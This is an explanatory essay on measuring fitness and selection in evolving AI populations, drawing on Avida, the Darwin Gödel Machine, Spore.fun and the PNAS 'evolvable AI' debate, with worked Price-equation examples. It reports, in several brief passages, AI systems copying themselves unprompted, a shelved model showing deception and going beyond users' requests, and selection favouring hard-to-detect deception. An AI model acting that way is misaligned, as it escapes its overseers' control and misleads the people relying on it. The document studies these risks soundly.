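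Avida, a later platform, combines emergent and assigned fitness. The programs in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* start with 100 instructions, copy themselves line by line and then divide. The experimenter chooses some logical operations, such as AND and OR, and any program that performs one gets more processor time. But the experimenter doesn't set how fast a program replicates. Suppose program A needs to execute 400 instructions to copy itself and can execute 100 per unit of time, so a copy takes four units. Program B needs to execute 500 instructions, but it performs a rewarded operation and can execute 200 per unit, so a copy takes 2.5 units. B therefore copies itself 1.6 times as fast as A. B can still die out by chance, because each new program in a full population replaces a randomly chosen one, as *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*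 explains.

Copying rate can also be misleading when many copies are defective. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes an experiment by Wilke and colleagues with pairs of Avida programs that shared an ancestor. One program in each pair had adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The second was less fit when mutations were rare, but it won once the mutation rate was high enough, because mutations did less damage to its offspring. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* calls this effect "survival of the flattest". For example, if a fast program makes ten copies and 40% of them work, it has four working offspring, while a slower one that makes six copies, of which 80% work, has 4.8. A fitness measure based on copying should therefore count only the copies that can themselves reproduce.

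### Neural networks that copy their own design

*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) describes neural networks that copy their own genotypes, which are strings of 100 bits. A separate, fixed network translates each genotype into a short program that specifies a new network's layers and settings. The new network trains on two tasks together, recognising handwritten digits and reproducing 100-bit strings. When it receives its own genotype as input, its output is the genotype of its offspring, and any copying errors are mutations. Offspring inherit the design but not the weights, which each network learns from scratch. A fine-tuned model on Hugging Face, by contrast, starts from its parent's weights.

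Fitness in this experiment is the product of survival and fertility, *VF*, which has the same form as Sober's *pe*. Survival, *V*, is the probability that an offspring's program runs without errors. Fertility, *F*, is the network's accuracy on 3,000 images held out from training.

The main experiment ran for 6,000 generations of 1,000 networks each, or about 73 days of computing at 17.5 minutes per generation. Twenty-four mutations spread through the whole population, and 16 of them changed the networks' design. The average number of copying errors fell from about 7 per genotype to 0.04.

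In several successful variants, mutations reduced the error rate by between 1.8% and 13% but also reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. Judged by accuracy alone, these variants would have seemed less fit. Another mutation, in generation 805, raised accuracy from 93% to 96% but increased errors from under 0.02 per copy to 5.5. Since 0.93/0.96 is about 0.97, this mutant was fitter than its parent only if its offspring survived more than about 97% as often as its parent's.

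In Shvartzman and Ram's experiment, copying arises within the networks, and survival emerges from the networks' own copying errors. But the researchers assigned fertility by writing a rule that gives more offspring to networks that are better at recognising digits, a skill that copying a genotype does not require. They nonetheless describe both copying and reproductive success as arising within the networks.

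### How the Darwin Gödel Machine breeds agents

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that a change would be an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. Its agents write and repair software by calling an existing language model. The model's weights stay fixed while the code around it evolves, including the agents' tools and workflow.

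A run begins with one agent in an archive. In each round, the system draws parents from the archive at random, with unequal probabilities. A separate language model reads the record of a parent's attempt at a task and proposes one improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The child first attempts ten programming tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive and attempts 50 more tasks, and the best performers go on to a total of 200. Agents never leave the archive, so any of them can become a parent much later.

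Zhang and colleagues generated 80 child agents in their main run, and 41 of them (51.3%) could still edit code. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and its best descendant solved 50%. The score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in another run on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. The successful changes were fairly ordinary. For example, later agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, and could make several attempts and choose the best.

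These improvements mostly carried over when the researchers swapped the underlying model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had not used, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent was only about one percentage point ahead of the first agent after the same swap.

### Why the best scorer may have fewer children

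An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score, α, and on the number of working children it already has, *n*. Its weight in the draw is

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The first factor rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The second factor falls as the agent produces more working children, which steers the search towards agents the system has rarely tried. An agent's probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

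| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

B is more than twice as likely as A to be the next parent, even though B has a lower score. If A had ten working children, even C would be slightly more likely than A to be the next parent. The benchmark score is one input to the fitness function, and an agent's expected number of offspring also depends on the rest of the archive.

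An agent's number of children also depends on when it was born. The first agent can become a parent in any of the 80 rounds, while an agent born near the end has almost no time to reproduce. The best agent of a run may have no children only because the run ended. As with derivative models, a fair comparison would count children over the same period after each agent's birth, such as 20 rounds.

Broken children also make selection differ from realised fitness. They don't count towards *n*, so a parent whose modifications always fail keeps its full chance of selection. It could be chosen five times and have no working children, which would give it lower realised fitness than an agent chosen twice that has two.

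The average number of working children per agent depends only on the size of the archive. Every archived agent except the first is the child of another archived agent, so 42 agents always have 41 archived children between them, an average of 0.98. Only the distribution of children among the agents is informative. Zhang and colleagues point to agent 24 in the main run, which led to a burst of later innovations. They also report that the ancestors of the best agent twice scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

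Tying reproduction more tightly to the score produced worse descendants in these experiments. A variant of the system that always chose the top scorer as parent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the normal system. On Polyglot it reached 30%, while three runs of the normal system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The Polyglot gap is too large to be easily explained by luck in the normal runs.

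The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from a different research group, evaluates an agent by its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), its designers found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for self-improvement. They therefore combine performance across an agent's clade, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes as the parent and all its descendants.

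Suppose agent X solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 54 of 180, while agent Y solves 24 of 60 and its descendants solve 99 of 180. X has the better score, 50% against 40%. But if all tasks count equally, Y's clade has solved 51% and X's only 35%, so Y is the better choice of parent. Harris's lineage exponent also takes descendants into account, but it measures growth in computing resources. The clade measure is an average of test results, so a clade with three excellent members can outrank one with 300 good ones.

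The populations in such experiments are still small. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) introduced a further successor and compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Polyglot. Both systems started from the same agent, which scored 50.8%. The older system reached 77.9% and the new one 93.2%, after each had created new agents only 24 times. That was enough to show a large improvement in performance, but it provides little information about the fitness of any particular trait.

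### Agents that pay for their own computing

Researchers pay about $22,000 for the computing in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. In Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and Phala Network launched in December 2024, the agents had to earn the money for computing themselves. Hu and Rong followed these agents for four months in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). They analysed public transaction records and 17,214 social media posts by the original agent, and interviewed the developers.

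Each agent combines a language model with a memory and a "genome" of settings, such as how often it posts. When created, it issues its own cryptocurrency token and promotes it on the social network X. Money from the token pays for the agent's computing. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can reproduce, and the software copies its genome with random changes. An agent whose token does not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, shuts itself down.

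A token's market value is its price multiplied by the number of tokens that could ever exist. With a billion tokens, a price of a twentieth of a cent is enough to reach the $500,000 threshold. The agent doesn't need to have received that much money, and holders could not all sell at that price. Hu and Rong call market value the "sole proxy for fitness", but the rule uses it as a threshold, so an agent whose token is worth $5 million isn't given ten times as many children as one whose token is worth $500,000.

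| Generation | Agents | Average number of children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

There were 13 births in all. The population grew for two generations and then shrank, and by 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with a token worth $1.1 million. Its realised fitness is 2 counting children, 13 counting all descendants, and zero counting only descendants alive on that date.

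The agents' inherited traits probably had little to do with these numbers. The second-generation agents, Adam and Eve, had identical genomes, and speculators poured money into both tokens almost as soon as they appeared, before either agent could have done much to earn it. Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced fitness more than any trait in the agents' original design did.

Traders known as snipers had the opposite effect. They watched for new tokens and immediately bought up the initial supply, which ruined several launches. The developers wrote a defence, then replaced it when it penalised ordinary buyers. An analyst who saw later launches fare better might wrongly credit natural selection for the developers' changes.

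Adam and Eve came to differ through their memories. After a period of separate conversations on X, Adam rejected a proposal to put "community DNA" into its offspring and Eve welcomed it. The developers then planned different rules for the two lines. Acquired differences could therefore affect later generations, and a record of the genomes alone would not show this.

People also had a formal role in reproduction. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes rules under which owners of a parent's tokens vote on proposals that determine its children's characteristics and purpose. The developers could shut down any agent, and X could suspend its account. So although the agents were financially independent, they did not control their own reproduction.

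*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an earlier self-funding program, which its creators ran in 2022 on a test network, where the currency has no real value. In 2026, EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* promotes Sovra, an AI cartoonist that "earns for its survival" and improves itself with help from people and other AIs. This is a vendor's description of its own showcase, and it covers survival and improvement but not reproduction. Spore.fun remains the better case for studying fitness, despite having only five generations, because it had recorded births and deaths.

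### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder settings, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems, as it did in Tierra.

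Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development was moving towards an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* that AI is still domesticated, a case he makes at length in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He objects that the machine's designers chose the benchmarks, so they decided which agents would do well. This objection is convincing, because the agents make the changes to their code but cannot alter the benchmarks or the formula that selects parents.

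A market or an open-weight library is a harder case because no one is in charge. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that models there are easy to copy and modify, and that many users, hobbyists and competitors shape fitness, which makes it more like an ecology than a farm. Even if a developer selects for docile models, platforms may later select for models that hold people's attention, and attackers may select for models that are good at attacking. Boudry answers that these many human selectors are still breeders. Thousands of people produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs, often without intending to, and the animals varied because people's tastes did. On this view, a harmful AI bred by criminals reflects their aims rather than blind selection.

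Boudry's definition of breeding is so broad that it would cover almost any population that depends on human choices. It might even cover Spore.fun, although someone who bought Adam's token in the hope of selling it an hour later was betting on other buyers, not choosing a trait for the next generation. Human selection can also favour traits that the people doing the selecting don't want. Barnyard grass in rice fields came to look like rice because farmers pulled out the plants they recognised as weeds.

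It may be more useful to ask whether a trait, most obviously deception, can spread against the wishes of everyone doing the selecting. Boudry argues that deceptive behaviour currently lowers an AI's fitness because developers retrain deceptive models and select against them. But developers can do this only when they notice the deception, so the remaining models may include some whose deception is harder to detect. The many-breeders argument doesn't settle whether this is happening, which is an empirical question.

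*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) adds that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. For example, an agent that fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000 has a 98% chance of getting through 200 tasks without such a failure. The objection is sound, but it concerns the quality of testing, since a system designed entirely by hand could have the same hidden fault.

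Researchers have reported AI systems copying themselves in tests, sometimes without being explicitly told to. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but believe it could make an ecosystem setting possible. For fitness to be emergent, the copies would also have to vary in heritable ways that affected how many further copies they left.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty. Boudry accepts that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and should probably be banned, but expects defenders to keep it in check, as they have with computer viruses. He also thinks that a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection unless someone programmed it directly. Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle in arguing for regulation before the danger is evident. Through the HUN-REN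 Centre for Ecological Research, they have called for complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. The records of Spore.fun and the Darwin Gödel Machine do not show that an ecosystem of AI agents already exists, but neither experiment shows how hard it would be to start one.

### Lineage records

A later letter in *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), proposes a way to make the distinction measurable. To judge whether an agent can "become a lineage", assessors would check whether it can create new instances, whether its changes persist in later ones, how variation arises, what selection rewards, and what outside resources it can use, such as web browsers and cloud computers.

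They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives), memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and the settings under which each version runs. On Hugging Face, the parent tag usually covers only the weights. A full record would show that Adam and Eve had the same genome but different memories, and whether an agent inherited its defence against snipers or a developer added it.

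To support estimates of fitness, each entry would need a permanent identifier, the parents' identifiers, the dates the version started and stopped running, and the reason it stopped. The records would also have to include failed offspring. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's records listed only its archive, they would omit the 39 children that could not edit code, and a parent with many failed offspring would look the same as one with none.

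Rana and Singh would make an agent's release conditional on fixed limits, including bans on acquiring cloud computing autonomously and on deploying itself without supervision. Spore.fun's agents, which rented their own computers, would probably not qualify. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on developers to comply. An agent that copied itself without permission would probably not file an entry, so investigators would have to reconstruct its ancestry from its weights, its outputs and any traces it left on the machines it used.

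## Estimating how strongly selection acts on a trait

A trait can become more or less common because models that have it leave more or fewer descendants than others, or because developers change it in the next version. With a record of parents and offspring, an analyst can use the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, to divide the total change into these two parts.

### Collecting the data

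The analyst first chooses a trait and a test that scores it. For a chatbot's tendency to flatter people, the score could be the share of test questions on which it agrees with a user's false statement. The analyst then lists every model in the population at the start of the period, including those that will have no offspring, and counts each model's offspring by the chosen measure over the same length of time. Finally, the analyst gives the offspring the same test as their parents.

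Small differences in how parents and offspring are tested can make comparisons between them misleading. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained copies of a language model to prefer owls and passed the preference down through ten generations by distillation. When asked to choose an animal, the tenth-generation models still mentioned owls in 21.1% of their answers with the default system prompt, but never without it. The preference was still present without the prompt, because the models' internal activity on the same questions was still shifted in the direction that owl training had produced. An analyst who tested the parents with the default prompt and the offspring without it would wrongly conclude that the trait had died out.

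A parent model that stays in use should count as one of its own offspring, with no change in the trait. Models trained from scratch have no parent on the list, so their effect needs a separate line in the results.

### The Price equation

For each parent, let *z* be its trait value, *w* its relative fitness and Δ*z* the average difference between its offspring's trait and its own. The change in the population's average trait is then

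Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The first term is the covariance of relative fitness with the trait. To calculate it, one multiplies each parent's deviation from the average trait value by its deviation from the average relative fitness, then averages the products. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term is the average transmission change, weighted by each parent's fitness.

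Suppose four chatbots agree with false statements at rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 descendants. The average trait value is 0.5 and the average number of descendants is 2.

| Model | Trait | Descendants | Relative fitness | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.15 |
| K | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | (−0.1) × (−0.5) = 0.05 |
| L | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
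| M | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

The products average 0.125, so if all the descendants had the same trait values as their parents, the average trait would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. If every developer instead lowers the trait by 0.2 in the successor, the second term is −0.2, and the average falls by 0.075, from 0.5 to 0.425. This matches the direct average of the eight descendants, of which one has a value of 0, one has 0.2, two have 0.4 and four have 0.6.

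Weighting by fitness matters when developers behave differently. If only M's developer lowers the trait, by 0.2, the second term is −0.1, because M is the parent of half the descendants. The trait's average then rises by 0.025. An unweighted average of the four transmission changes would be −0.05, which would give the wrong total.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives the equation in two steps, one for each term. The first step gives each parent a weight proportional to its number of offspring, which moves the average from 0.5 to 0.625 in the example. The second replaces the parents' values with those of their offspring, which moves the average from 0.625 to 0.425. Harris calls the second term the mutation term, but in a population of AI models much of this change is likely to be deliberate, like the one-directional changes of licence on Hugging Face.

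Newcomers add a third step. If two chatbots trained from scratch, each with a value of 0.9, join the eight descendants, the average of all ten is 0.52. Selection contributed +0.125, redesign −0.2 and newcomers +0.095. These add up to only +0.02, so someone who compared only the two averages would see almost no change.

### Why a covariance doesn't establish a cause

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any list of parents and offspring. It separates selection from redesign arithmetically but does not show why M left four descendants. Developers might have built on M because it was the only free model of the four, without ever noticing its flattery, and the covariance would still be 0.125. The covariance could also be due to chance, since even identical models vary in how many offspring they leave.

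The second term can include changes caused by market pressure. If M's developer made the successor less flattering because customers had complained, that change appears in the equation as transmission, not selection. A negative second term therefore doesn't mean that developers resisted the market.

The best way to test whether a trait affects fitness is to run an experiment. A developer could make two versions of a chatbot that differ only in how readily they agree with false statements, assign them to customers at random, and compare how many customers keep using or build on each version. Outsiders can rarely run such an experiment, but they can compare models that differ in the trait and are otherwise similar.

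One such comparison is between models from the same developer. Suppose that, of the four chatbots, one developer made J and K and another made L and M. The first developer's models have an average trait of 0.3 and an average relative fitness of 0.5, while the second's have 0.7 and 1.5. The covariance between these averages is 0.1. Within the first developer's pair the covariance is zero, since J and K have equal fitness, and within the second's it is 0.05, so the average within developers is 0.025. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies this idea to organisations made up of people and AI systems, and divides the covariance into selection between groups, among the humans within a group and among the AIs within a group.

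Four fifths of the apparent selection for flattery is therefore a difference between two developers, who may also differ in reputation, price and number of existing customers. The remaining 0.025 comes from comparing a single pair of models that share those advantages, L and M, which may differ in other ways.

The equation also describes a generation exactly only after the fact. Forecasting the next generation would require knowing its covariance, which can change as soon as buyers' preferences or the competing models change.

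### Measuring the strength of selection

Biologists have several measures of how strong selection is. The table applies them to the four chatbots.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection differential, *S* | Covariance of relative fitness with the trait | 0.125 | How far selection moves the average, before any transmission change |
| Selection gradient, β | Slope of relative fitness against the trait, which is *S* divided by the trait's variance | 0.125/0.05 = 2.5 | How steeply fitness rises with the trait |
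| Opportunity for selection, *I* | Variance in relative fitness | 0.375 | The most that selection could do to any trait |

The selection differential, *S*, is measured in the trait's own units, so a differential in flattery can't be compared directly with one in response speed. Dividing each differential by its trait's standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, makes them comparable. Flattery has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so selection moved its average by 0.56 standard deviations. The selection coefficient, *s*, is a separate measure that compares two variants.

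A gradient of 2.5 means that a chatbot whose flattery rate is 0.1 higher tends to have a relative fitness 0.25 higher. The gradient is useful for comparing populations when some vary more than others. Suppose buyers reacted just as strongly to flattery in another group of chatbots, but the flattery rates had a tenth of the spread, leaving buyers much smaller differences to choose between. The gradient would still be 2.5, but the variance would be a hundredth as large, so the differential would be only 0.00125.

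A straight-line fit can miss selection for intermediate values. If chatbots with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 leave 1, 4 and 1 descendants, the differential and the gradient are both zero, although the middle chatbot's share rises from a third to two thirds. Adding a *z*² term to the regression reveals this selection by fitting a curve instead of a line. A negative coefficient on this term, with a peak inside the observed range, indicates selection for intermediate values. A positive coefficient, with a low point inside the range, indicates selection for both extremes.

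The opportunity for selection, *I*, is a good first calculation because it requires no trait data. If every model leaves the same number of offspring, *I* is zero and selection cannot be moving any trait. *S* can be at most the trait's standard deviation times the square root of *I*. For the chatbots, that limit is 0.137, and the actual *S* of 0.125 is 91% of it. *I* is also the proportional rise in average fitness under Fisher's theorem, which was 12.5% in the earlier example of models with 4, 2 and 2 offspring. A high *I* doesn't prove that selection is acting on anything, because luck also makes numbers of offspring unequal.

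### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders want to know how much the next generation will change before they raise it. They use the breeder's equation,

*R* = *h*²*S*

where *R*, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next and *h*² is the trait's heritability. If a farmer breeds only from cows that give 10 litres more milk a day than the herd's average, and heritability is 0.3, the daughters should give about 3 litres more than the old average. The other 7 litres came from things such as better feed, which the daughters don't inherit.

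To estimate heritability, one can plot the trait values of offspring against those of their parents and measure the slope. A fine-tune is compared with its one parent, and a merge with the average of its parents. The slope is the fraction of a difference between parents that reappears, on average, between their offspring. With a heritability of 0.4, the chatbots' differential of 0.125 would produce a response of 0.05.

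The equation assumes that the average would stay the same without selection. This is a reasonable assumption for cows over one generation but a poor one for software. In the worked example, every successor scores exactly 0.2 below its parent, so the slope is 1 and the breeder's equation predicts a rise of 0.125. The average actually falls by 0.075. The fix is to add a term *D* for the change that would occur if every parent left the same number of offspring:

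*R* = *h*²*S* + *D*

Here *D* is −0.2. The addition shows that a trait can be perfectly heritable and still disappear if every developer removes a little of it.

The original equation is still useful for comparing two ways of choosing parents. If a laboratory applies the same training to every parent it picks, *D* is about the same whichever it picks. With a heritability of 0.4, choosing parents that average 0.1 above the rest should then make the offspring 0.04 higher than they would otherwise be.

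### Does ancestry predict performance?

There is little data on the heritability of AI models' traits. The largest relevant study, *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025), tested whether knowing a model's relatives helps to predict its benchmark results. It used 2,934 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks, and took the models' family links from their descriptions on the site.

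They compared three methods. The simplest averages the results of a model's close relatives on each question. The second ignores ancestry and uses a model's architecture, size and type. The third combines ancestry with patterns in which models answer which questions correctly. It gives each model a list of numbers that summarises its strengths, and a penalty during fitting keeps parents' and children's lists similar.

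One experiment used only models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, with 105 for training, 20 for adjusting the methods and 18 for testing. The other used models from many families, with 2,534 for training and 200 for testing. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual overall performance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Method | 18 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B | 200 models from many families |
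|---|---|---|
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Architecture, size and type | 0.460 | 0.256 |
| Ancestry combined with answer patterns | 0.719 | 0.579 |

The results from many families are good evidence that related models perform alike. The Qwen results are much less certain because they come from only 18 test models. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.367 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.7.

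Tamura and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning and merging greatly change a model's ability to follow instructions, while specialised knowledge and complex reasoning stay closer to the parent's. Among the Qwen models, the average of relatives had a correlation of only 0.175 for instruction-following, compared with 0.612 for a test of multi-step reasoning. But in the larger experiment the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.373 and 0.379. The conclusion may hold within the Qwen family, but these data do not establish it more widely.

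None of these correlations is a heritability, because a correlation shows how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If three parents score 40, 50 and 60 and their offspring score 70, 71 and 72, the correlation is perfect, but the slope is 0.1, so selecting better parents would hardly improve the offspring. The best method's correlation of 0.719 reflects both ancestry and answer patterns from models across the training set. Even the simplest method measures resemblance among relatives in general, because a model's relatives can include its own offspring.

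Relatives can also be alike for reasons other than descent. A company that fine-tunes its own base model may use the same private data in both stages, so parent and child would do well on the same questions even if little passed through the weights. Biologists separate inheritance from the effects of a shared home by moving young animals to unrelated parents. Similarly, an AI laboratory could apply the same five training recipes to each of ten base models. The slope across the 50 offspring would then measure how much of the parents' differences remains after the same training.

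The result would still apply only to the population measured. Heritability is the inherited share of a trait's variation, so it falls if the parents become more alike, even if inheritance works as before. This may be why averaging relatives worked less well within the Qwen family, whose models are all about the same size, than across many families.

### Losses in transmission

Experiments on single lineages can't measure heritability, which requires parents that differ, but they can measure transmission change. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, each model had exactly one successor, so selection played no part. The original owl-loving models mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After the first students, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value each generation. Selection would have to raise the average by about 11% per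 generation to offset this.

The students never saw the word "owl". They trained only on number sequences their teachers wrote, with everything but digits and punctuation removed. The untreated model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. But Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because the first model in each produced unusually many usable number sequences, and they caution that the rate of decline describes only these three. In another lineage, the first model answered mostly in words, so very little of its output passed the filter and the trait did not persist.

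Transmission change can also differ greatly between traits in the same offspring. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a model that passes on a "genome" and trains its child on that genome and on text the parent generated. A child trained on two billion tokens answered 28 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with the parent's 79, and its success rate on a set of easy functions was 39%, compared with the parent's 81%. But the child still passed on the genome quite faithfully, since 11 of the 16 offspring it produced were exact copies of the genome.

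### Correlated traits

Large models are usually more capable than small ones, so selection for quality can look like selection for size. Suppose each of ten models has four offspring, plus four more if its quality is high, minus two if it is large, because large models cost more to run.

| Type of model | Number of models | Offspring of each |
|---|---|---|
| Small, low quality | 4 | 4 |
| Small, high quality | 1 | 8 |
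| Large, low quality | 1 | 2 |
| Large, high quality | 4 | 6 |

The five large models average 5.2 offspring and the five small ones 4.8, so the share of large models rises from 50% to 52%, a selection differential on size of 0.02. But at either level of quality, a large model leaves two fewer offspring than a small one. Large models spread despite this disadvantage because they are usually the high-quality ones.

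A selection gradient with several traits separates the two. The analyst regresses relative fitness on size and quality together, and each slope gives the effect of one trait with the other held fixed. Here the gradient is −0.4 for size and +0.8 for quality. Peter and Rosemary Grant used this method on Galápagos finches after a drought in 1977 and found gradients of 0.43 for bill depth, 0.23 for weight and −0.17 for bill length. Among birds of equal weight and bill depth, a longer bill was a slight disadvantage.

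The differential measures how selection changed the mix of models, and it correctly shows that large models gained. Deciding whether to make a model smaller requires the gradient, which separates the effect of size from the effects of the other traits in the regression. The gradient does not correct for traits left out of the regression. If the high-quality models also had better documentation and the analyst did not record it, the gradient for quality would include the effect of documentation.

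Such a regression also needs enough models that break the usual pattern. In the example, only two of the ten do, the small good one and the large poor one. Without them, every large model would be good and every small one poor, and no statistical method could separate the effect of size from the effect of quality.

### When the measure changes the sign

The covariance between a trait and relative fitness can change sign depending on how fitness is measured, just as the spam filter's selection coefficient was positive by running copies and negative by derivatives. Counting derivative models, the four chatbots left 1, 1, 2 and 4 descendants. Suppose that over the same period their numbers of running copies were multiplied by 4, 2, 1 and 1, because the companies that run the most copies prefer blunt answers. The relative fitnesses are then 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the covariance with flattery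 is −0.125, compared with 0.125 when counting derivatives.

Both figures are correct, because flattering models are gaining descendants while blunt ones are gaining copies. But an analyst who calculates several covariances and publishes the largest can make almost any trait appear to be under strong selection. It is therefore best to choose the measure before looking at the results.

### Candidates discarded before release

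Public records list only the models that developers chose to release, but much selection happens earlier. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. In late September, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the release. Ray writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. This model has a fitness of zero by any count of public use or derivatives, and most datasets would not list it.

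Leaving such models out can reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose the developers of the four chatbots had also trained two more, each with a flattery rate of 1, and discarded both. The parents' average would then rise from 0.5 to 0.667. The discarded models have no descendants, so the parents' average weighted by offspring would stay at 0.625, and the differential would change from +0.125 to −0.042. Selection would therefore favour flattery among released models but slightly oppose it among all the models that developers trained.

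In public data, selection among candidates looks like redesign. Suppose M's developer trains three candidate successors with flattery rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and releases the last. Outsiders see the trait fall from M's 0.8 to 0.4 and record a transmission change of −0.4. From the developer's records, they would learn that the candidates averaged 0.7, so training changed the trait by only −0.1 and choosing among the candidates changed it by −0.3.

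The number of candidates can be large. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models also appear on the site, but they disclosed this and based their analysis on two million votes.

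Keeping one candidate out of 27 is extremely strong selection. The survivor has a relative fitness of 27 and the others have zero, so the opportunity for selection is 26, compared with 0.375 for the four chatbots. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 should be about two standard deviations above the average. Some of that lead would be luck, and if half the variation in scores came from chance in the voting, the winner's true advantage would be about half as large as it appears.

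Discarding a candidate doesn't necessarily end its lineage. 鲍's Chinese news article *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that OpenAI planned to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model. The base could therefore have many descendants even though GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. Whether they inherit the deceptive behaviour depends on where it arose. If it came from the final training, which OpenAI planned to investigate, a successor made from the base may not have it. If it was already present in the base, OpenAI would have to remove it from each successor separately. Only the company has the records to tell these cases apart, so an estimate from public data describes selection among released models and may have the wrong sign for development as a whole.

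## Separating selection from chance and popularity

Even with complete records, a trait that has no effect on success can be more common among the models with the most offspring. A few models may have been lucky, or developers may have chosen them because other developers already had. How often luck alone produces such a pattern depends on population size, and the number of models is usually the wrong measure of that size.

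### Drift and effective population size

Biologists usually describe drift with the Wright–Fisher model, in which the population has a constant size and each member of a new generation copies a parent picked at random from the previous one. Suppose half the AI models have a quirk that doesn't affect which models are copied. In the next generation, the share with the quirk will typically differ from a half by about 16 percentage points if there are ten models, by 1.6 points if there are 1,000, and by 0.05 points if there are a million. These changes accumulate until every model has the quirk or none does.

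In real populations, some parents leave far more offspring than random picking would give them, which speeds up drift. The effective population size, *N*ₑ, is the size of the Wright–Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, extend the concept to traits that people learn from one another. If each individual has one parent and the population stays at a constant size *N*, then

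*N*ₑ = (*N* − 1)/σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. In the Wright–Fisher model this variance is about 1, so *N*ₑ is about *N*.

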